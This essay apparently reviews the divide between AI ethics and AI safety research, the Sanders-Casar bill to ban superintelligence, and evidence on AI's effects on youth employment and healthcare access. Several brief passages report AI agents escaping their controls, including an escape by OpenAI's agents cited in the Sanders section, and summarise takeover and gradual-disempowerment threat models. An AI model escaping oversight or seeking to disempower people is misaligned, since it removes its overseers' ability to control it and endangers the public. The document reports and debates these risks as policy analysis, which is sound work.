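*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for shared problems in 3,555 papers. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from an earlier collection of safety papers and from 35 safety laboratories and researchers. Ethics and safety researchers both study how to explain what a model does, whether benchmarks measure what they should, where training data comes from, and how AI is used maliciously, but their aims often differ. Ethics researchers ask whether a person can act on the explanation they receive for an automated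 decision, while safety researchers more often want engineers to be able to monitor and control the model.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the divide:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement means declining to take up its arguments.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means acknowledging its concerns while continuing with a separate agenda.
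- Critical bridging means being open about disagreements and working together on particular problems.

They recommend critical bridging for shared research problems, but they do not claim that the two communities or their philosophies should merge.

A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, except for 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. Of the scored papers, 95.4% were classed as disengaged, 72 papers as compartmentalised coexistence, 59 as critical bridging and 32 as radical confrontation.

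The 95.4% figure makes the divide look worse than it is. It includes papers that mention the other field only in passing, which make up more than a quarter of the total. Most of the others never mention it, but a paper on making image recognition more reliable has little reason to discuss welfare decisions. Omitting that topic is not the "deliberate refusal" that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use to define disengagement.

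Under the scoring rules, a paper counted as coexistence or bridging only if it at least argued that the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety were connected. That standard was met by 131 papers, four times as many as were confrontational. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.5% of ethics papers were.

These counts are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, and their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. They then changed some of their own scores after reading the explanations the model generated, so the higher final agreement they report is not a fully independent check.

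The bridging papers also cover a narrow range of subjects. About 30% deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a model should follow. None deals with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers address. Researchers have connected the two fields mostly through questions about values and governance, and hardly at all through engineering.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reason

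Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered a more practical argument in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had observed that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, people who think we have duties to nature can support the same endangered species law as people who think a rare plant or animal might provide a medicine.

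Stix and Maas thought that people with near-term and long-term concerns could cooperate on selected AI policies. For example, a union and a safety group could support the same policy without agreeing on whether extinction risk is real or whether it matters more than unfair dismissal.

How far the two agendas can be combined depends on how many policies serve both. Of the six policies in the table, four are ones that advocates of both agendas could support, and two mainly serve one side. A compute threshold applies extra rules to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation.

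| Policy | Use against frontier risks | Use against immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Alerts regulators when agents escape their controls | Reveals repeated errors in clinics and benefits offices |
| Independent audits | Test for dangerous abilities and weak security | Test for inaccuracy and discrimination |
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to control their agents | Compensates people whom a faulty system has harmed |
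| Whistleblower protection | Helps laboratory staff disclose hidden dangers | Helps staff at an insurer or agency expose harmful software |
| Compute thresholds | Pick out the most capable models | Little, because most decision software is far too small |
| Right to appeal a benefits decision | Little | Lets a person get a wrong decision reversed |

The four shared policies overlap less than they appear to, because a law has to define what it covers. Under Senate Bill 53, California's frontier AI law, a state agency's wrongful cut to someone's home care would not count as a reportable incident. The law's whistleblower protections also focus on catastrophic risk, so they would not help an employee who found that an insurer's software was refusing valid claims.

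Auditing different harms requires different skills. Someone who can test whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen may know little about employment discrimination. A single audit law would still require both kinds of auditor, and someone would have to decide how much to spend on each.

Liability works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. Those conditions are much more likely to be met when a faulty program injures a patient than when a disaster kills millions of people. No company could pay for such a disaster, so frontier advocates also need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

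Whistleblower protection is the easiest of the four for the two agendas to share fully, because a legislature could protect anyone who reports a serious danger from AI without deciding which dangers matter most.

Some evidence suggests that people who dislike the other side's framing still want similar oversight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers in the bridging group discussed public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reporting. So did 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confronted the safety field, but only 1 of the 21 ethics papers in the bridging group. The numbers are small, but the 7 papers fit Stix and Maas's idea well, since the two sides can cooperate on audits without accepting each other's worldview.

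### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh's earlier paper, *Two types of AI existential risk*, makes a more ambitious argument for joining the agendas. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society's institutions. Eventually a shock that a society with stronger institutions would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

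If this is right, someone worried about human extinction should also care about surveillance and propaganda now, and even people who think superintelligence is a fantasy would have a reason to take existential risk seriously.

The argument holds only if the harms make each other worse. Some plausibly do, since people who have often been fooled by fake videos may ignore a true warning during an emergency. But a patient may die because a sepsis program missed the case, with no effect on the power grid or the next election. Societies also repair damage, as the Arkansas home-care case showed. Kasirzadeh shows how a collapse could happen, but not that the damage is growing faster than people can repair it.

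Defending present-day victims on these grounds also has a drawback. A government that ranked harms by their contribution to existential risk would probably put the harm to the people in Arkansas near the bottom, even though they were entitled to a fair decision whether or not an unfair one made the collapse of civilisation more likely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, makes a related argument about human labour as a source of political power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI can do nearly all of people's work more cheaply, a government can raise its revenue from AI companies and run its offices with few people, so it has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can then use their wealth to influence laws, which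 makes it harder for citizens to reverse the process.

The 2023 writers' strike shows the bargaining power that workers could lose as AI improves. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI partly because studios could not easily make programmes without its members. If AI could write the scripts just as well, a strike would cost the studios much less.

This argument avoids Thorstad's main objection to the usual takeover story, because competition between companies and between states would be enough even if no AI system sought power. It also makes job loss a frontier risk, which is why it is the best of these arguments for a single agenda.

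The argument's weak point is the link between work and political influence. Politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions, even though retired people no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Some give their citizens money but little say in government, although Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests the outcome depends heavily on which institutions exist before the money arrives.

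If Kulveit and colleagues are right, unions should use their bargaining power while they still have it. Phillips, writing in Jacobin, called for organised labour and state regulation to form a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers, an approach that would serve both agendas.

### How Sanders moved from jobs to loss of control

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a U.S. Senate bill that addresses both sets of worries. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the building of large AI data centres until Congress had passed several protections. The government would have to approve AI products before their release, checking for threats to working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to adopt policies to prevent job losses and to share AI companies' wealth with the public. New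 data centres could not raise household electricity bills and would have to create union jobs.

Sanders was already worried about extinction in March. The bill's findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", and executives' predictions of how many jobs it will replace. In June he proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

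On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Both were better known for warning about mass job loss. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, describe them as leading voices on the left on that issue. Earlier that year, Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people.

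Sanders and Casar's reasons in September for banning superintelligence were mostly about control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, they cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, the use of AI to create new viruses, and companies' unkept promises to stop if their models became unsafe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* put Sanders on the side of the "doomers".

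Sanders has long objected to a few rich people making economic decisions for everyone else. He made much the same argument about AI when he said that the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", but he now also thinks their decisions could kill people on a vast scale.

### What the bill would do and who supports it

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would ban developing or deploying either kind, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

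The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that "advanced" means a system whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, even though it would stop much of their employers' work. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path.

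Some people who want stricter rules think the Sanders-Casar bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but told reporters that a "more measured approach" was necessary, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban that only the United States adopts.

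The alliance with the right is also limited. Sanders attended a September conference on AI with Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, and Axios reports that the two are united in opposing data centres. That shared opposition is not an endorsement of the bill, which was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the much milder Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams reports would have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely.

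### What the bill leaves out

The one-page summary of the Sanders and Casar bill contains no measures on job losses, medical care, benefits decisions or discrimination. The new department would have a broad duty to protect the public from AI, so it might address these issues later. But all the specific tasks in the summary concern frontier systems, dangerous capabilities or superintelligence. A program that decides how many hours of care a disabled person receives would be far below the threshold for the pause.

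The bill could also take useful AI away from people. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate such research. If so, the ban would apply to models that hospitals, schools and small businesses may already use.

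Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Reason has the better argument, because a court would apply the bill's text, not Casar's hopes for it. Congress could fix this by defining the traits more narrowly, but as written the bill conflicts with the case for wider access to AI.

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. This bill would be narrower than the September bill and much narrower than the March one, which had put jobs and civil rights alongside the future of humanity.

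Sanders had already put those other aims in separate bills, so he has not given up on them. But his record is better evidence that a politician can pursue both agendas than that a single law can serve both.

### Who sets the terms of a joint agenda

Many people who work on immediate effects fear that the better-funded side would dominate a merged agenda. That side could pay for more researchers and lobbyists, write the first draft of a bill and decide what to give up in negotiations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger, that one community will mention the other's concerns to deflect criticism without changing its own priorities. They ask how funding affects the divide but do not study it.

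Some evidence supports the fear that policymakers will neglect AI's immediate effects. At Bletchley Park, governments left fairness and data protection out of their plan for further work. Casar's November proposal omitted the measures on jobs and civil rights that were in Sanders's March bill.

Neither case shows that money was the reason. Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss frontier AI. Sanders and Casar were responding to alarming news about OpenAI's agents, and Casar wanted Republican votes. But a union or a welfare lawyer would lose out whatever the cause, so the objection is still a good one even if its explanation is wrong.

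A group could protect its own demands more easily under the limited agreements that Stix and Maas proposed than in a full merger. For example, a welfare rights group could make its support for a frontier bill conditional on a right to appeal, with its own budget and regulator, and withdraw that support if negotiators remove that part. An organisation that had merged its staff and funding with a safety group would find it much harder to withdraw.

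Separate provisions offer only partial protection, as the postponement of the EU's high-risk rules shows.

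## What AI is doing to jobs

Job loss is central to the immediate-effects agenda, and Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a frontier risk too. The evidence up to 2026 suggests that companies are hiring fewer young people in some of the occupations AI can help with most. It does not show that AI has reduced total employment.

### How economists look for an effect

A payroll record can show that a company employs fewer people than before, but not whether AI is the reason. Economists therefore look for patterns that AI would probably cause, such as weaker employment in the jobs whose tasks AI does best.

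Occupational exposure measures the share of a job's tasks that current AI can do or help with. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) took lists of tasks from a US government database and had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this by itself, and half if it would need extra software. If a model could halve the time for four of a job's ten tasks by itself, and for two more with extra software, the job scores 0.5.

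Such a score describes what AI could do, even if nobody uses it that way. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts how often people's conversations with Claude concern the tasks of each occupation. It also separates people who hand a task to Claude from those who work on it with Claude.

Economists rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Brookings describes several prominent studies that use this method. It assumes that, without AI, employment in more-exposed jobs would have changed in the same way as in less-exposed jobs. That is a big assumption, because programmers and care workers differ in many other ways.

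Comparing people within the same company removes some of these differences. A company that loses a big customer may cut all kinds of jobs, so if only the jobs exposed to AI decline, the lost customer is a less likely cause.

### What "19% below their peers" means

The most widely discussed result is that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less-exposed jobs.

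A hypothetical town had 100 programmers and 100 care workers of this age in November 2022. By June 2026, it has 89 young programmers and 110 young care workers. That is 21 (19%) fewer young programmers than the 110 it would have if programming had grown as fast as care work.

This does not mean that 19% of the young programmers lost their jobs. There are only 11 fewer, and employers may not have dismissed any. Programmers leave the age group when they turn 26, and companies may have hired too few to replace them.

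The town also has almost as many young workers as before, 199 instead of 200. Suppose ten people who would have become programmers went into care work instead. The comparison counts each of them twice, as a loss to programming and as a gain to care work. Without those ten moves, the town would have 99 programmers and 100 care workers, and the gap would be 1%.

Very different changes can produce the same 19%:

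| Young programmers (100 in 2022) | Young care workers (100 in 2022) | Gap | Total (200 in 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 110 | 19% | 199 |
| 81 | 100 | 19% | 181 |
| 105 | 130 | 19% | 235 |

In the last row, no group has fewer jobs than in 2022. AI could have caused the gap, but so could anything else that affects programmers and care workers differently.

### The American payroll records

The 19% figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. The sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month.

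The real figures are close to the first row of the table. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%, while every older group grew. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded there was no evidence of widespread job displacement. The gap for young workers has kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

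The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. The Bank of Canada found something similar for workers in general. Since 2019, unemployed Canadians have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, but workers in those occupations have not become noticeably more likely to lose or leave their jobs.

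The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. For young workers, employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to Claude. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with about a 10% larger fall, and the link was weaker for older workers. Employment did not fall in the same way where people mostly used Claude to help them work. The decline in exposed jobs was also sharpest in the American states where people use Claude most.

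One possible explanation is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than from years of practice. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge, so a company may need fewer of them while still needing the experienced workers who would have trained them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found patterns that fit this idea, but they call their results descriptive and say they did not estimate AI's causal effect.

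### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed. Another cause is plausible because US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, and those that stop expanding usually stop hiring beginners first.

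Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain young workers' slower employment growth in occupations more exposed to AI. They added a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Builders, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates but not very exposed to AI. With or without that measure, young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The test is useful but not conclusive, because the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss what the 2022 increases did to office jobs.

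Another possible explanation is that technology companies over-hired during the pandemic and then cut back. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms lowers it only slightly.

The records back to 2018 do show a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure, to about 17 points below its 2018 and 2019 level, so over-hiring during the boom cannot easily explain the whole decline.

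Remote work could matter too, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reports research suggesting that working from home makes companies less willing to hire young people. Lambert and Schindler studied online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. In the payroll records, however, allowing for remote work reduces the 18-point gap only to about 15 points.

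Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, which is not statistically significant. Economists cannot tell from the payroll records which of two explanations is right. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may hurt graduates because it can do what they learned at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect that economists want to measure.

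The result is also hard to apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, where it could have been zero. The gaps in the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed most for education, health and public administration. The decline in young people's office jobs is therefore fairly well established, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

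Company-level studies give some support to the AI explanation. AI World describes work by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who used CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 companies. They counted a company as adopting AI if it advertised for people to integrate it. From early 2023, these companies sharply slowed their hiring of junior staff while senior employment kept growing. But the companies that chose to adopt AI may already have been planning to employ fewer junior staff.

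Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates within firms point in the same direction, but they vary in precision and changed when the team processed the data differently. AI probably explains some of the fall in hiring, but the evidence as a whole does not show how much.

### France, Canada and Denmark

*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) compared hiring across occupations since late 2022. Permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations exposed to generative AI, but total headcount did not discernibly fall. This resembles the American result, though fewer permanent hires do not necessarily mean lower youth employment, because companies can still hire young people on temporary contracts.

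In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study from November 2026 reportedly found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). If AI were the main cause, hiring in those jobs should have fallen less.

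An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of how exposed a job was to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States.

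*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI is the main problem for young Canadians. The weakness in the job market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Many teenagers work in shops and restaurants, where a language model can do little of the work. Royer and Tapp found that the slowing economy clearly explains part of the weakness. AI may still matter in particular jobs, since Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Statistics Canada found a large fall in hiring for roles that involve a lot of coding.

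For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They asked who was using AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, or roughly an hour a week.

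These findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of employees in the American records. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, 80 of them that young, an 11% fall in young workers removes about nine people, while 2% growth in older workers adds about 18. Total employment rises even though graduates find it noticeably harder to get in.

The studies also look at different people and periods. A survey of workers' pay can show that AI has not harmed people with jobs, but it can easily miss people no company hired. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own, while the American records run to June 2026. Canada's weak economy has reduced hiring in so many occupations that any extra effect of AI would be hard to see.

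### Why better AI has not yet meant mass unemployment

AI's ability to do paid work has improved far faster than these employment figures have changed. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

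A 41.3% success rate does not mean AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers, because a client who tries an agent first must check its work and still pay a person when it fails. On a $600 project, a 2.5% success rate saves an average of $15 per attempt, which would hardly pay for the checking. At 41.3%, the average saving is about $248, so trying the agent first makes sense if running it and checking its work cost less than that. By this reasoning, freelance work could change quickly, because each project has a clear brief and the client has no employee to dismiss.

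Most jobs are harder for AI to take over than a project, because an employee also finds out what needs doing, deals with colleagues and customers, and takes responsibility for mistakes. If AI does half of these tasks, the company may cut staff, but it may also lower its prices and sell more, or give the employee other work. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes these two opposing effects and concludes that the net result is still uncertain.

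Companies have also been slow to benefit from the AI they already have. A Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 found that two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). For 38% of firms, the main obstacle to using it more was that they had too few uses for it. Signal49 reports that almost 90% of firms in Canada that adopted AI said their employment had not changed.

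This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations take years to change how they work, but it is not a reason to expect the same results to continue. The French firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. None of the employment studies covers the period since agents reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so they mostly describe the effects of much weaker systems.

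### The latest unemployment and layoff figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, which is low by historical standards. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to about 178,000 people leaving the workforce. Only people who are looking for work count as unemployed, so a graduate who gives up and goes back to university does not raise the rate.

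AI also creates some jobs. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, though factory work may be of little use to someone who trained as a programmer.

Figures for layoffs attributed to AI come mostly from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They gave AI as the reason for 28% of these cuts (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

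CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures, gives totals of 20,992 announced job cuts linked to AI in November and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month total is 160% higher than in the same months of 2025, and AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period.

These numbers are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has replaced. They record the reason an employer gives, and nobody checks it. A company that has lost sales or hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Amazon, by contrast, described its cuts as reversing excessive recruitment during the pandemic, according to The Globe and Mail. The monthly totals also depend on when a few large companies make announcements, which is why November's was more than 16 times October's.

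An announced cut may also take years, or never happen. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs until 2030. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. Announcements that named this work would be much easier to check.

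The count can be too low as well as too high. A company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce, and the payroll records do show reduced hiring. Even if it is accurate, a count of 20,992 is small in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month.

### What governments do for people who lose their jobs

Most government help for displaced workers predates generative AI. In the United States, a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. It did not cover workers replaced by software, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Since 2025, Singapore has paid lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause, up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months while they look for work or train.

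The French Treasury says the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT. It recommends that public authorities help affected workers change occupation, but leaves open which kind of help works.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) offers some evidence from an older programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance. It compares similar workers who got different treatment largely by chance, because some officials approved applications more readily than others. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't. By then they no longer earned more per year, which suggests that new skills can lose their value too.

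Wage insurance also looks promising. If a displaced worker takes a job that pays less, the government temporarily makes up part of the difference. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied a version for Americans aged 50 and over by comparing people just above and below that age. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme probably paid for itself. It might suit an older bookkeeper who loses a job to AI, if other jobs are available.

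Neither policy helps a 23-year-old who never got a first job, because both cover only people who have lost one. The best evidence for this group comes from programmes that train people for particular jobs with employers who are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found lasting earnings gains of between about a tenth and a third. One of the most successful, Year Up, prepared young adults without degrees for entry-level work in IT and finance. The trials took place before ChatGPT, and those entry-level jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. A government copying Year Up today would have to choose different occupations or find employers who still want beginners.

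## What AI is doing to healthcare access

AI can affect who gets medical care in three ways. Patients ask chatbots whether they need a doctor, clinicians use AI to diagnose illness or get through more work, and insurers and hospitals use it to help decide who qualifies for treatment. Researchers have learned far more about whether AI gives correct answers than about whether patients end up healthier. Only two of the main studies, one of breast screening in Sweden and one in Nairobi clinics, recorded how patients fared. The others mostly counted correct answers, approvals or treatments.

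### Patients who ask a chatbot first

Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information gave this as a major reason. For someone who lives a day's walk from a clinic, sound advice could prevent an unnecessary trip or prompt them to go when they need urgent care.

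Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well chatbots help people make medical decisions. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults in Britain, read a description of a medical problem as if it had happened to them at home. They listed what might be wrong and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly chosen groups each used a different chatbot, and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

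When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The group without chatbots did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. (If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the others would have.) Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 45% of the time, about the same as the group without chatbots.

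The models did well alone because they had every relevant detail. Patients have to know which details matter, and many participants didn't. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition roughly 70% of the time, so some of the drop in accuracy was already present in their replies.

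The rest came afterwards, when people had to recognise the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but a chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

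The chatbots in this trial date from 2024, and current models may be much better at asking for missing details, but higher exam scores don't show that they are. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a problem that fewer than 20% of its users got right. Bean and colleagues also tested the chatbots with simulated participants, who did better than the real people and predicted poorly where real people would fail. Much of the research on health chatbots has the same weakness as these tests. Of 286 articles in the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, 184 assessed the quality of the chatbot's output.

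OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its product for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 60 written cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

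The 64 answers covered only two emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 further answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, ChatGPT Health never advised too little urgency, so the error rate of about half does not apply to emergencies in general. The product handled textbook emergencies well and did badly when the danger depended on how the patient's condition was developing.

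It also recommended more care than people needed, usually a doctor's appointment, in 83 of 128 answers about conditions they could safely treat at home. This is safer for the user than recommending too little care, but where doctors are scarce, each unnecessary appointment takes a place from someone else. Its suicide warnings were inconsistent. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers about one suicidal patient, but in none once the researchers had added normal laboratory results.

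Some of these problems may shrink if people learn how to use a chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, most of them in rural areas. About half took short video lessons before their consultation, including how to start a conversation. They then scored 2.95 on a five-point scale for understanding their own health needs, against 2.34 for the rest. This fits the British evidence that people leave out important details. But everyone in the trial used the chatbot, partly because there were too few doctors to provide a comparison with ordinary care, so the trial did not test whether the chatbot was better than nothing.

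### Clinicians who use AI

People with medical training seem to benefit more from the same kind of tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which details to type in and could tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one.

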